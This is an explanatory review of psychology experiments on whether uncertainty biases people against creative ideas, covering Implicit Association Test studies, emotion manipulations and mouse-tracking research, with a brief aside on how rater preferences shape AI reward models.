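# Experiments on bias against creative ideas under uncertainty

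## What the experiments ask: creativity, uncertainty and judgement

Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether people judge new ideas more harshly than familiar ideas of equal quality, and whether feeling uncertain makes them harsher. They have also tested whether managers are worse at predicting the success of a new idea than people who produce such ideas. The experiments grew out of an older observation that organisations and schools say they want creativity but often reject it.

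Barry Staw, a creativity researcher at the University of California, Berkeley's business school, stated the observation most bluntly in a 1995 book chapter, "Why No One Really Wants Creativity". Olien (2014), in *Inside the Box*, calls the chapter an indictment of the way American culture treats new ideas. Staw wrote that most people are "satisficers rather than searchers for the optimal or desired solution" (quoted in Tunguz, 2017, *Bias Against Creativity*), meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Unless they are held accountable for how they decide, he argued, they think carelessly or copy the preferences of whoever will evaluate them. A manager might therefore turn down an idea she likes because she expects her own boss to dislike it. Starbuck (1995), in *How Organizations Channel Creativity*, a chapter in the same book as Staw's, holds that most organisations have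 plenty of members with creative ideas and that all organisations ignore or suppress some forms of creativity. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence of bias, because a firm that turns down most proposals will turn down most of the creative ones even if it has no bias against them.

Westby and Dawson (1995) asked college students how typical various personality characteristics were of a creative child, then asked elementary school teachers to rate their favourite and least favourite pupils on those characteristics. Ratings of the favourite pupils correlated negatively with the creative profile, and ratings of the least favourite correlated positively. Yet the teachers said they enjoyed working with creative children.

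A second study by the same pair suggests that the contradiction may arise because teachers meant something different by "creative" than researchers did. When Westby and Dawson compared the first ratings with the teachers' own picture of a creative child, the favourites matched it slightly better than the least favourites, though the difference was not statistically significant. In a later summary, Westby remarked that children seem to need "desirable" characteristics before teachers will consider them creative. Some of the traits on the researchers' list may simply be difficult to deal with in a classroom, and in any case the teachers were rating children rather than ideas.

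*Teachers Don't Identify Creativity Equally in All Students. Why That Matters* (Heubeck, 2025) describes a more recent University of Georgia study that addressed a different question. Teachers rated how far each of 243 elementary pupils thought or behaved "in an original way" compared with others in the same grade. Among pupils whom teachers considered behaviourally at risk, those who did better on creative tasks received lower originality ratings. Sofiia Kagan, the study's lead author, suspects that disruptive behaviour masks their potential. If so, these teachers were failing to see originality rather than seeing it and disliking it.

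### Why novelty leaves usefulness in doubt

In this literature, a creative idea is one that is both novel and useful. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, calls some version of this two-part definition by far the most common, and proposes a third criterion. By the two-part definition, a tissue-paper umbrella isn't creative because it wouldn't keep the rain off, and neither is an ordinary umbrella, because it isn't new.

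A creative idea's novelty makes its usefulness hard to judge. Someone assessing a new kind of umbrella can't draw on the years of use that show how well an ordinary one works. *The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010) lists what the evaluator of a novel idea may not know, including whether it is practical, whether it contains errors and whether it will work reliably a second time. A person who endorses the idea also risks failure and social rejection, and cannot be sure when the work will be finished. Because people find uncertainty unpleasant and try to reduce it, they can come to associate novelty with bad things even if they value it. The New Atlantis published the objection that most novel ideas are poor and that suspicion of them may be rational.

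This kind of doubt can decrease even when the idea stays the same. In *The innovation bias*, Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish a creative idea from an innovation, by which they mean a creative idea that someone has put into practice. An innovation has already been shown to work to some extent.

The experiments usually set creativity against practicality, meaning how usable and workable an idea seems. The contrast is slightly awkward because a creative idea is by definition useful as well as novel, yet Mueller and colleagues count "useful" among the words that stand for practicality. Preferring practicality over "creativity" in such a test is therefore closer to preferring usefulness over novelty than to disliking ideas that have both.

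### Four judgements about one idea

"Wanting" and "rejecting" creative ideas can refer to at least four things: liking creativity in general, recognising that a particular idea is creative, choosing the idea or staking money or reputation on it, and predicting how well it will do, which researchers call creative forecasting.

Other researchers have made similar distinctions. In a review of four decades of studies, *Understanding the Receiving Side of Creativity*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe creativity as adding value to an organisation only after people perceive, evaluate and adopt it. In *Subjective valuation as a domain-general process in creative thinking*, Battistello, Moreno-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) divide one person's evaluation of ideas into three steps: monitoring how original and adequate each idea is, assigning it a value (how much the person likes it), and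 selecting the idea with the highest value. They had 73 people produce word associations, drawings and uses for objects, and then rate these and some ready-made ones for likeability, adequacy and originality. How much people liked an idea depended on both its adequacy and its originality, in much the same way in all three tasks. Earlier work by the group had found that people differ in how much weight they give to each quality, so two people can agree that an idea is original and still disagree about whether they like it. However, many of the ideas were the raters' own, and people may well treat a stranger's idea differently.

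A hypothetical example shows how the four judgements can differ. Suppose an inventor offers a chain of household shops a kitchen bin that freezes food scraps, so that they don't smell and need to be taken out only once a month. Ruth, a buyer for the chain, sincerely says that she loves original products. She immediately recognises that the bin is new and could be useful, and gives it 6 out of 7 for creativity, but she guesses that the chain would sell only 2,000 in a year and declines to stock it. Daniel, another buyer, finds talk of creativity tiresome. He gives the bin 3 out of 7 because he sees it as only a small freezer with a pedal, but he guesses that 8,500 would sell and would stock it. A rival chain of the same size stocks the bin and sells 9,000.

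Ruth likes creativity and recognises it, but her forecast is off by 7,000, while Daniel, who does neither, is off by 500. In an experiment that measured only attitudes and creativity ratings, Ruth would have seemed the better judge of new ideas.

Only the forecasts can be checked against an outcome. Liking creativity has no right answer, and a creativity rating can be judged only against other people's ratings. Teresa Amabile defines an idea as creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", a well-known definition quoted in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* (Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch, 2023). If the other buyers agree with Ruth, Daniel is in the minority, but no later event can prove him wrong.

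Choices are harder to judge because they also depend on shelf space, margins and how much a failure would hurt. Ruth's refusal looks bad given the rival's sales, but a buyer with an accurate forecast of 9,000 might still have had good reason to say no. Forecasts are also hard to judge because, as Greul and colleagues point out, an idea's true value becomes clear only once someone has carried it out. If every chain had refused the bin, nobody would know whose guess was better.

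In their experiments on uncertainty, Mueller and colleagues measured people's attitudes to creativity and their recognition of creative ideas. They did not ask participants to forecast anything, so the results cannot show that anyone predicted badly.

### Attitudes, novelty and effect size

An explicit attitude is a liking or disliking that a person reports when asked. For example, Ruth might rate the word "original" 6 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). People may answer in ways that make them look good, which is a real concern when nearly everyone admires creativity. Researchers therefore also infer implicit attitudes from how quickly people respond or how they move, without asking for their opinions.

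The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a computer sorting task. In one round, a participant presses one key for creativity words and pleasant words, and another for practicality words and unpleasant words. In another round, creativity words share a key with unpleasant words, and practicality words with pleasant words. Sorting faster in the first arrangement counts as favouring creativity over practicality. Reis and colleagues instead tracked the movement of the computer mouse. If the cursor bent towards a self-driving car on its way to an ordinary one, they inferred some attraction to the self-driving car.

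Explicit and implicit attitudes can disagree. *Assessing the validity of the Self versus other interest implicit association test* gives the example of someone who says they like maths but feels an instinctive aversion when faced with a maths problem. The implicit attitude is not necessarily the hidden, true one. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) prefer to use "implicit" to mean that the attitude is measured indirectly, not that it is unconscious. People can often predict their own IAT results, according to *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures*. When the same people take an IAT twice, their two results correlate at only about 0.50 on average, which Greenwald and colleagues consider good enough for comparing groups but not for diagnosing one person from a single test.

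Novelty can also be objective, meaning how far an idea departs from what a field or group already has, or subjective, meaning how far it departs from what one evaluator knows. The freezing bin may be new to every shop in the country but familiar to Daniel, whose brother built the prototype. Greul and colleagues concede that "objective" novelty is never fully objective, because it rests on what an audience collectively perceives as new. Even one person's perception can shift. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is It New?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that perceptions of novelty changed with regulatory focus, roughly whether a person is intent on gaining something or on avoiding a loss. If Ruth marks the bin down, she may be reacting to how much it differs from other bins or to never having come across one, and an experiment has to be designed to distinguish the two.

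Researchers use effect sizes to compare results across experiments. The most common is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups). Suppose one group of shoppers rates the bin's creativity 5.0 on average, a group that feels uncertain rates it 4.5, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1.0. Then d = (5.0 − 4.5) / 1.0 = 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shopper picked at random from the first group has about a 64% chance of giving a higher rating than one picked at random from the second.

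When the same people give both ratings, researchers often report dz, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the shoppers' ratings fall by 0.5 on average and the standard deviation of those falls is also 0.5, dz is 1.0. This is twice the earlier d for the same half-point drop, so a dz from one experiment and a d from another are not directly comparable. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives the customary labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8), but warns that they are arbitrary. For example, an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter a great deal even at d = 0.1, which is below the value labelled small.

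### Two sources of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" in these experiments can mean doubt about the idea itself, such as whether the bin's motor will last or whether people will pay for the electricity. It can also mean doubt about something unrelated, as when Ruth is waiting to hear whether her department will close. Mueller and colleagues used both senses. In one experiment, they told participants that they might receive extra payment through a random lottery, which had nothing to do with any idea. In another, they used statements such as "I feel uncertain about this idea" to check how uncertain participants felt.

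Doubt about an idea is relevant to judging it. If Ruth has reason to think the bin's motor may fail, she should lower her sales forecast, and doing so isn't bias. The possible closure of her department, however, is not evidence about the motor or customers. If it still lowers her forecast, or her rating of how creative the bin is, something other than the bin's merits is affecting her judgement.

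A fall in willingness to back novel ideas under unrelated uncertainty is harder to interpret than a fall in forecasts. With her job in danger, a flop may hurt Ruth more, so she could reasonably decline to back a product even if she rates its prospects as highly as before. Unrelated uncertainty can also lead to uncertainty about the product itself. A person who already feels uneasy may start to find faults in the bin and report honest doubts that she would not have had on a calmer day.

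### How raters' choices train AI models

Human judgements of unfamiliar work also shape AI models, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer pays human raters to score or compare a model's outputs, typically by picking the better of two answers to the same request. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on many such choices, so that it gives a higher number to the answer a rater would probably prefer. In a common version, the predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their two numbers. Equal numbers mean a 50% chance, and the chance rises as A's number increases relative to B's. The developer then uses the reward model to score new answers from the original model, which is trained to produce more of the kind that scores well. The reward model can score far more answers than any group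 of people could read, and it can apply the raters' shared tastes to all of them. If raters tended to mark down unusual answers of equal quality, one would expect the reward model to learn the same tendency and the trained model to give fewer such answers. This is an inference from how the method works, and whether raters do mark down such answers is an empirical question. In the terms used for Ruth and Daniel, the rater is making a choice. Someone can check whether that choice was right when the answers are solutions to an equation, but no later event will show this when they are poems.

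## The 2012 experiments on uncertainty and attitudes to creativity

Mueller and colleagues published two experiments on uncertainty in *Psychological Science* in January 2012. In one, they used a lottery to make people uncertain, and in the other, they used a short essay to make people less tolerant of uncertainty. In both experiments, these people said they liked creativity about as much as the comparison group did, but showed less preference for it on an Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the essay experiment, they also gave lower creativity ratings to an unusual running shoe.

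### How the sorting test works

During an IAT, words appear one at a time in the middle of a screen, and the participant presses a left or right key to put each word in its category. Mueller and colleagues used four categories:

- creativity, with words such as "novel", "creative", "inventive" and "original"
- practicality, with words such as "practical", "functional", "constructive" and "useful"
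- good things: "rainbow", "cake", "sunshine", "laughter", "peace" and "heaven"
- bad things: "vomit", "hell", "agony", "rotten", "poison" and "ugly"

The standard test has seven blocks of trials. *Why Reject Creative Ideas?* (Lee, Chang and Choi, 2017) describes the full sequence of a very similar test. Participants began with 20 practice trials sorting practicality words (left key) and creativity words (right key), then 20 sorting good words (left) and bad words (right). The next two blocks, of 20 and 40 trials, combined all four categories, with practicality and good on the left key and creativity and bad on the right. Participants then practised for 20 trials with the keys for creativity and practicality swapped. In the last two blocks, again of 20 and 40 trials, creativity shared a key with good, and practicality with bad. Half of the participants did the two pairings in the opposite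 order, because whichever pairing comes first tends to look slightly stronger.

In the combined blocks of a standard IAT, words from the two topics alternate with good or bad words. A participant might press right for "novel", left for "sunshine", left for "useful" and right for "vomit". After a mistake, a red cross appears and the participant has to press the correct key. The test is based on the assumption that people find it easier to use one key for two categories if they already associate them.

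Researchers turn the response times into a score called D. Suppose that Ruth, the buyer from the earlier example, takes the test. In the short combined blocks she averages 900 milliseconds when creativity shares a key with good and 840 when it shares a key with bad. In the long blocks she averages 760 and 730. If the standard deviation of her response times is 300 milliseconds in both the short and the long blocks, then

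D = ½ × [(900 − 840)/300 + (760 − 730)/300] = ½ × (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15.

Ruth was slower when creativity was paired with good, so she has a positive score, which counts as an implicit bias against creativity relative to practicality. A negative score would count as a preference for creativity. Dividing by the spread of her response times makes the score depend less on her general speed. The standard procedure also drops any answer that took longer than ten seconds and excludes anyone who gave more than a tenth of their answers in under 300 milliseconds, because such people are usually just pressing keys.

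Taken literally, the published description of the subtraction would give scores the opposite sign. If the researchers had scored the test that way, their conclusion would be backwards. They probably didn't, because they report that people who were more open to experience, and people who said they liked creativity more, tended to have lower bias scores, as one would expect if high scores mean bias against creativity.

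### The lottery experiment

Mueller and colleagues recruited 73 people with an average age of about 23. They told 28 of them that a random lottery, not their performance, would decide whether they received extra payment. The other 45, the baseline group, had no chance of extra money. In a pilot study with 82 people, the lottery had produced stronger feelings of uncertainty than a baseline condition. Everyone also filled in a questionnaire about openness to experience, a personality trait closely related to creativity, so that the researchers could adjust for it.

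The lottery group's average IAT score was 0.15, and the baseline group's was −0.23. The combined standard deviation of the two groups is about 0.50, which gives d = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, close to a large effect by convention. A difference at least this large would be very unusual if the lottery had no effect (p = .001).

Participants also rated their feelings about creativity words and practicality words on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.37 for creativity and 5.43 for practicality. Explicit bias, the practicality rating minus the creativity rating, did not differ reliably between the groups. The reported averages of 0.02 for the lottery group and −0.11 for the baseline group are inconsistent with the reported overall average of 0.06. The minus sign is probably a misprint, but the difference between the groups is small either way.

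A weakness of this experiment is that the groups differed in more than uncertainty. The lottery group had a possible bonus to think about and knew that effort wouldn't affect whether they got it, while the baseline group had no bonus. A third group with a guaranteed bonus would have helped to separate uncertainty from these other differences.

### The essay experiment

For the other experiment, Mueller and colleagues drew on the idea that creative problem solving takes both divergent thinking, in which people search for many answers, and convergent thinking, in which they then narrow those answers down to the best one. They suspected that looking for the single best answer makes people want to get rid of uncertainty, and that this desire brings out negative associations with creativity.

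Seventy undergraduates had to write an essay arguing that every problem has just one correct solution, and another 70 had to argue that there is always more than one. Both groups then took the same IAT and gave the same explicit ratings as in the lottery experiment. The one-solution group averaged 0.07 on the IAT and the many-solutions group averaged −0.16. With a combined standard deviation of about 0.45, d is 0.52. Explicit bias was almost identical in the two groups, at 0.20 and 0.22 respectively.

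Afterwards, participants read about a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, to cool the foot and reduce blisters. They rated it from 1 to 7 on six words related to creativity. The average rating was 5.06 in the one-solution group and 5.76 in the many-solutions group (d ≈ 0.70). A separate sample of 36 undergraduates, who had written no essay, had earlier given the shoe 5.82 for creativity. This suggests that the one-solution essay lowered the ratings, rather than the many-solutions essay raising them, although comparing separate samples is a bit risky.

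Even the lower average is more than a point above the middle of the scale, so the one-solution group still thought the shoe was creative. Nobody in the experiment had to reject the shoe or decide whether to buy it or invest in it, although the article's subtitle says that people "desire but reject creative ideas". The words on the scale included "novel" and "original", and none of those listed in the article is about usefulness. A low rating therefore meant mainly that the shoe seemed less new or inventive, and a participant who gave one could still have wanted the shoe.

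Mueller and colleagues argue that implicit bias caused part of the fall in ratings. They tested this by estimating the essay's effect on the ratings with and without adjusting for each person's IAT score. If the essay lowers ratings only by making people implicitly biased, the effect should disappear among people with the same IAT score. Adjusting for the score reduced the effect from −0.64 to −0.56, a difference of 0.08, or about an eighth of the original effect. The rest must have come about in some other way, or through an implicit attitude that the IAT captured poorly. The researchers' 95% interval for the part that passes through implicit bias runs from −0.24 to −0.02, so that part may be larger than an eighth or almost nothing.

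Even that eighth may not be causal. The researchers randomly assigned the essays but couldn't do the same with IAT scores. People who already liked new things might score lower on bias and also find the shoe more original, without either causing the other. The analysis adjusts for openness to experience and explicit bias, which helps, but other traits may matter.

Participants also reported how uncertain they felt about the shoe. The one-solution group felt more uncertain (4.36 against 3.87 on a seven-point scale), as the researchers had expected. But across all participants, Mueller and colleagues report a correlation of −0.01 between feeling uncertain about the shoe and rating it as creative, and −0.13 between feeling uncertain and implicit bias. If feeling uncertain about an idea makes people see it as less creative, those who felt most uncertain should have given the lowest ratings, and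 they didn't. With 140 people, a true correlation stronger than about −0.2 would be hard to reconcile with this result. The researchers could reasonably reply that the effect depends on wanting to reduce uncertainty, not on how uncertain a person feels about one shoe, but they measured only the feeling.

### A dislike of creativity or a weaker liking?

The researchers conclude that uncertain people have a bias against creativity relative to practicality. They write that these participants associated words like "vomit", "poison" and "agony" more with creativity than with practicality. This is true only if the uncertain groups' scores are above zero, not just higher than the other groups' scores.

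One can check this from the averages, standard deviations and group sizes in the published article. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the group size gives the standard error, which is roughly how far a group's average is likely to be off by chance. For the lottery group this is 0.54 / √28 = 0.10, so the average of 0.15 is about 1.5 standard errors above zero. Researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The following table gives the same calculation for all four groups. It uses summary figures rather than individual scores and does not adjust for openness to experience.

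| Group | People | Average IAT score | Standard errors from zero (t) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 28 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| Baseline | 45 | −0.23 | −3.3 | −0.37 to −0.09 |
| One solution | 70 | 0.07 | 1.4 | −0.03 to 0.17 |
| Many solutions | 70 | −0.16 | −2.9 | −0.27 to −0.05 |

Neither uncertain group's average differs reliably from zero, whereas both of the other groups clearly preferred creativity. The data therefore fit a milder reading, in which people normally have an implicit preference for creativity and uncertainty removes it. The Association for Psychological Science's press article *Is There A Hidden Bias Against Creativity?* reports that the researchers had checked a group of college students before the study and found overwhelmingly positive associations with creativity, which is consistent with the normal preference that the milder reading assumes.

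The calculation doesn't prove that uncertain people are neutral, because a small negative bias also fits the numbers. Combining the two uncertain groups, with more weight for the more precise average, gives about 0.09, with a 95% interval that only just includes zero. The calculation also doesn't weaken the finding that uncertainty shifts IAT scores, because that finding depends only on the difference between groups. If uncertainty only removes the preference for creativity in someone like Ruth, she would treat an original bin and a practical one alike on a bad day, whereas with a real bias against creativity she would lean towards the practical one.

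All of this assumes that a score of zero means no preference, which researchers dispute. In Blanton, Jaccard and colleagues' *Toward a Meaningful Metric of Implicit Prejudice* (2015), a reanalysis of published data on racial and ethnic bias, people who behaved neutrally tended to have IAT scores above zero. For race tests, their analysis put the true neutral point about half a standard deviation above zero. Greenwald and colleagues defend zero with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents, which relied on a theory of how a person's associations are related. For example, if a woman strongly associates herself with women, then the more she likes women, the more she should tend to like herself. The theory predicts a pattern among measures of these three associations that should appear only if zero is the neutral point on each measure. The results fitted the prediction very closely.

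That is good evidence for zero in general, but it doesn't guarantee that zero is neutral for a particular pair of word lists. Greenwald and colleagues warn that a category can wrongly look disliked if its words are unfamiliar or hard to sort. "Constructive", for instance, was a practicality word, but a participant could easily hesitate over whether it belonged with creativity. Such hesitation would shift everyone's score in the same direction, whether or not they felt uncertain. It couldn't easily explain the difference between the groups, but the uncertain groups are so close to zero that even a small shift could change whether they score above or below it. Half a standard deviation here would be more than 0.2, well above their combined average of 0.09.

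### Other explanations for the results

An IAT score is relative, so it can move towards bias against creativity because someone likes creativity less or because they like practicality more. If Ruth is worried about her job, "useful" may become more attractive to her while her feelings about "novel" stay the same, and her score would still shift. Mueller and colleagues write "relative to practicality" when they report their results, but not in the title. They could also answer that the comparison is realistic, since organisations often choose between a new option and a practical one. The shoe ratings didn't involve a comparison with practicality, so liking practicality more can't by itself explain why they fell.

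The essays raise a different problem. Arguing that every problem has only one correct solution comes close to arguing against looking for new ones, so participants who did this may have persuaded themselves to like creativity less. Their explicit attitudes would then probably have changed too, but those barely differed between the groups. The lottery involved no such argument and still shifted IAT scores. Each method therefore partly makes up for the other's weaknesses, but only the essay experiment included a product to rate, so self-persuasion remains a possible explanation for the ratings.

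The researchers also used only one product, and people may have doubted that nanotechnology could do what the description promised. However, the 36 students in the earlier sample found the shoe very practical, rating it 5.85 out of 7. If doubts about the technology had lowered the creativity ratings, people who felt more uncertain about the shoe should have rated it lower, but the correlation was almost zero. The lack of ratings for an ordinary shoe is a harder problem to answer. The one-solution essay might have made people give lower ratings of every kind, and the experiment can't distinguish that from a bias against novel ideas without ratings of a familiar product.

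The samples were also small. The lottery experiment had 73 participants, and the 95% interval around its d of 0.76 runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.3. The intervals for the essay experiment are roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for implicit bias and 0.4 to 1.0 for the shoe ratings. The effects are therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they could be anything from small to very large. Other research gives some reason to expect the lower end. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants and found that such procedures often shifted implicit measures by less than d = 0.30. Procedures that induced threat or particular moods were among the weakest. The studies covered many subjects, and attitudes to creativity may be unusually easy to shift, but an effect of 0.76 from telling people about a lottery would be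 surprisingly large.

Forscher and colleagues found larger changes in implicit measures when a procedure taxed people's mental resources. This suggests that the lottery might also have worked by distracting people. People who are wondering whether they'll win money may find it harder to keep switching between categories, which can change their IAT scores even if their attitudes stay the same. The D score is less sensitive to general mental ability than older scoring methods, but distraction could still affect it.

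A more basic objection is that IAT scores may have little to do with behaviour. Meta-analyses disagree on how well implicit measures predict what people do. In the essay experiment, IAT scores correlated moderately with the shoe ratings (−0.33, against −0.24 for explicit bias). With 140 people, the difference is small enough to be chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the implicit measure captured something more important than people's own reports.

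Even if implicit attitudes and behaviour are correlated, changing the attitude may not change the behaviour. Forscher and colleagues found that the procedures generally changed behaviour only trivially, and that changes in implicit measures did not account for the changes that did occur. A contributor to Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?*, a discussion among philosophers and psychologists, calls this arguably the paper's most striking finding, but urges caution because the statistical method was new and relatively untested. If the finding holds for creativity, uncertainty might change a manager's IAT score without making her reject more ideas. Only a small share of the shoe effect passed through implicit bias, which also suggests this.

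Mueller and colleagues suggest that institutions may unknowingly cause an aversion to creativity by requiring gatekeepers to pick the single "best" and most "accurate" idea. This is plausible, but it goes well beyond what the essay experiment tested. Unlike an undergraduate rating a shoe, an editor choosing between manuscripts has expertise, time and a reputation to protect.

### Fear, anger and unpleasant pictures

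No other researchers appear to have published a direct replication of either experiment, using the same procedure and materials. The original article's online supplement contains one additional study by the same team. Mueller later studied how an evaluator's mindset and role affect the recognition of creative ideas. The closest to a replication is the experiment by Lee and colleagues, who used a similar IAT but created uncertainty through emotion.

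The experiments relied on a theory that each emotion involves a characteristic way of interpreting a situation. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but a frightened person doesn't know what will happen next, while an angry person usually feels sure about what happened and who is to blame. Happy people also tend to feel certain. Fear should therefore produce more bias against creativity than either anger or happiness if uncertainty causes the bias, but the same amount as anger if unpleasantness causes it.

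The researchers randomly assigned 192 students at a South Korean university to watch one of three short videos. The 65 in the fear group saw a scene from the horror film *Paranormal Activity 3*, the 66 in the anger group saw a news report about physical abuse of children at a daycare centre, and the 61 in the happiness group saw a wedding scene from the romantic comedy *About Time*. Everyone then took the IAT and rated their explicit attitudes. They also rated the creativity of two ideas: self-driving vehicles that communicate with each other to improve traffic, and roads that generate electricity when people walk on them.

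The fear group averaged 0.08 on the IAT, the anger group −0.15 and the happiness group −0.20. The fear group differed from the other two combined by a d of about 0.6, similar to the 2012 results. Explicit attitudes again didn't differ. The fear group also found the ideas less creative, by about half a standard deviation. Accounting for implicit bias reduced this difference by around two fifths, compared with an eighth in the essay experiment. Lee and colleagues call this full mediation because the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant (p = .066), but "full" is too strong because most of the difference remained.

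The result supports uncertainty over unpleasantness as the explanation, since the angry students' results were similar to those of the happy students. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show uncertainty was the cause, because they never measured how uncertain the participants felt. Fear and anger also differ in other ways, and the ghost story was fiction while the daycare report was real. A hopeful group would have been useful, because hope is pleasant but also involves uncertainty. The researchers didn't include one because they doubted they could reliably produce hope in a laboratory.

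There was also no neutral group, so fear may have weakened a preference for creativity or the other two emotions may have strengthened it. Like the uncertain groups in 2012, the fear group was not reliably above zero on its own (t is about 1.5), but all three groups' averages were slightly above zero. Combining them in the same way as before gives an average of about 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.15. If zero is neutral on these tests, the evidence favours a slight implicit bias against creativity under uncertainty, in addition to the lost preference. The calculation is rough, since it mixes two countries, two languages and three ways of making people uncertain. The bias it suggests is about a third of the size of the baseline group's preference for creativity.

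Mastria, Agnoli and Corazza (2019), in *How does emotion influence the creativity evaluation of exogenous alternative ideas?*, did include a neutral condition and uncreative ideas. They showed 55 students in Bologna 252 pictures, which were pleasant (such as romantic couples), neutral or unpleasant (such as mutilated bodies). After each picture, the students saw a proposed use for an everyday object and rated how creative the use was from 1 to 5. The uses had come from other people, and two experts had already judged their creativity. A bicycle, for example, could be a means of transport (not creative), a slide (moderately creative) or a chandelier (highly creative).

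If bad feelings make people mark down novelty, the unpleasant pictures should have lowered the ratings of both moderately and highly creative uses. Compared with neutral pictures, they lowered the ratings of moderately creative uses by 0.23 points. Ratings of highly creative uses were about 0.05 points higher after unpleasant pictures than after neutral ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mastria and colleagues suggest that people had more doubt about whether the moderately creative uses would work. That may be right, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and they hadn't measured doubt.

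The students also rated highly creative uses only 0.14 points above moderately creative ones, but moderately creative uses 1.90 points above uncreative ones. It is therefore strange that unpleasant pictures affected only one of the two creative levels, and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

Pleasant pictures raised the students' ratings of uncreative uses, such as using a bicycle for transport, by 0.12 points compared with neutral pictures, and raised those of highly creative uses by about the same amount. The essay experiment couldn't detect this kind of general effect of a good mood, because everyone there rated a single novel shoe. The picture study is a limited test of the 2012 findings, since the researchers varied how pleasant the pictures were rather than how uncertain people felt, and they didn't use an IAT. Reis and colleagues used a different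 implicit measure, hand movements, in four preregistered experiments on innovations, a related kind of idea. They found the opposite result, with people drawn towards the innovations.

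## Habit, familiarity and the word "creative"

Mueller and colleagues attribute the bias to a wish to reduce uncertainty, but people may reject creative ideas for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty. They may dislike anything labelled "creative". Employees of a struggling company, for example, might take a promised "creative solution" as a warning of layoffs. People may also have given the usual response so often that any other takes effort, or they may prefer familiar ideas to new ones.

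These explanations predict different things. If the word is the problem, people should avoid any option labelled creative, even a use for an object they have never heard of. If habit is the problem, they should hesitate only when they already have a usual response, and seeing the alternative a few more times should do little to overcome years of practice. If familiarity matters most, seeing a creative idea just once or twice should make people like it more.

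The habit explanation draws on older research into how people use objects. In *Can Habits Impede Creativity by Inducing Fixation?*, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who repeatedly draws with a pencil, comes to associate it with drawing, and may then find it hard to see other uses for it. Psychologists call this difficulty fixation, and it can occur without any dislike of new ideas.

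### Following the hand

Much of the evidence on habit comes from mouse tracking. A participant clicks a box at the bottom of the screen, two options appear in the upper corners, and the participant moves the cursor to one of them while the computer records its position, typically around 70 times a second. Researchers assume that people start moving before they have finished deciding, so the cursor's path reveals something about the decision. *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices* gives the example of a dieter who starts moving towards a picture of ice cream, then changes their mind and chooses the apple, whereas a key press would have recorded only the final choice.

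Researchers measure how long the participant takes to start moving the mouse, how long the movement takes, and how far the path strays from a straight line. Suppose Ruth has to pick the creative use of a spoon. "Eating soup" is in the upper left corner and "planting seeds" in the upper right. On the scale used in several of these experiments, each target is 100 units to the side of the starting point and 200 units above it. If Ruth moves straight up for 100 units before turning towards "planting seeds", the area between her path and the direct line is a triangle of ½ × 100 × 100 = 5,000 square units. When she has to pick the usual use, she moves up only 40 units before turning towards "eating soup", so the area is 2,000. Researchers count the difference of 3,000 as a pull towards "eating soup". They compare the two movements because hardly anyone moves a mouse in a straight line.

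Moritz Reis, a psychologist at the University of Würzburg, and four co-workers used this method in *Sticky tradition impedes selection of creative ideas* (2024). In one experiment, 51 adults chose freely between a traditional and a creative use for each object. In the other, the researchers told 51 participants which use to select, because people who choose freely may pick the creative use half-heartedly, or mainly for objects whose usual use is dull. In both experiments, people who selected the creative use showed a pull towards the traditional one on the way to it.

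The article describes this behaviour as strongly biased towards tradition. Reis and colleagues later put the effects at about dz = 0.40 and called them small. If the differences follow a bell curve, a dz of 0.40 means that roughly two thirds of people are pulled more towards the traditional use than the creative one. The effect size doesn't show why, because the creative uses were unusual and, in the prompted version, also labelled as creative.

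### Creative uses for a Driftron

The Würzburg laboratory separated the effect of the label "creative" from the effect of habit by inventing objects. In a preregistered experiment, 78 adults selected uses for everyday objects such as a spoon, and another 78 selected uses for imaginary ones such as a "Driftron". Both groups saw the same pool of uses. For the imaginary objects, a use that was labelled creative for some participants was labelled traditional for others. Nobody could have a habit of using a Driftron, so only the label could make the "creative" use less attractive.

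Participants first had 90 seconds to learn which use of each of three objects was traditional and which was creative. They then did 30 trials, in which the letter T or C indicated what to select, and afterwards were tested on which use was which. They completed four of these rounds, each with new objects. The analysis left out any round in which a participant misremembered a use.

With real objects, movements to the creative use took longer (dz = 0.52) and bent more towards the alternative (dz = 0.60). With imaginary objects, neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Both effects differed statistically significantly between the two groups.

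A small dislike of the label is still possible. With 78 people and a t value below 1, the 95% interval for the imaginary objects could reach a dz of about 0.34. The test may also have been less sensitive with these objects, because participants took longer to start moving and then moved along straighter paths. They may have been recalling the right answer before they moved the mouse, in which case any reluctance about the word "creative" could have passed before there was a path to record.

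The result is also compatible with the 2012 experiments, in which only the uncertain groups lacked a clear implicit preference for creativity. The participants who learned about Driftrons had nothing at stake and no particular reason to feel uncertain. A proper test of whether uncertainty turns people against the label would repeat the imaginary-object experiment with people waiting, for example, for the result of a lottery.

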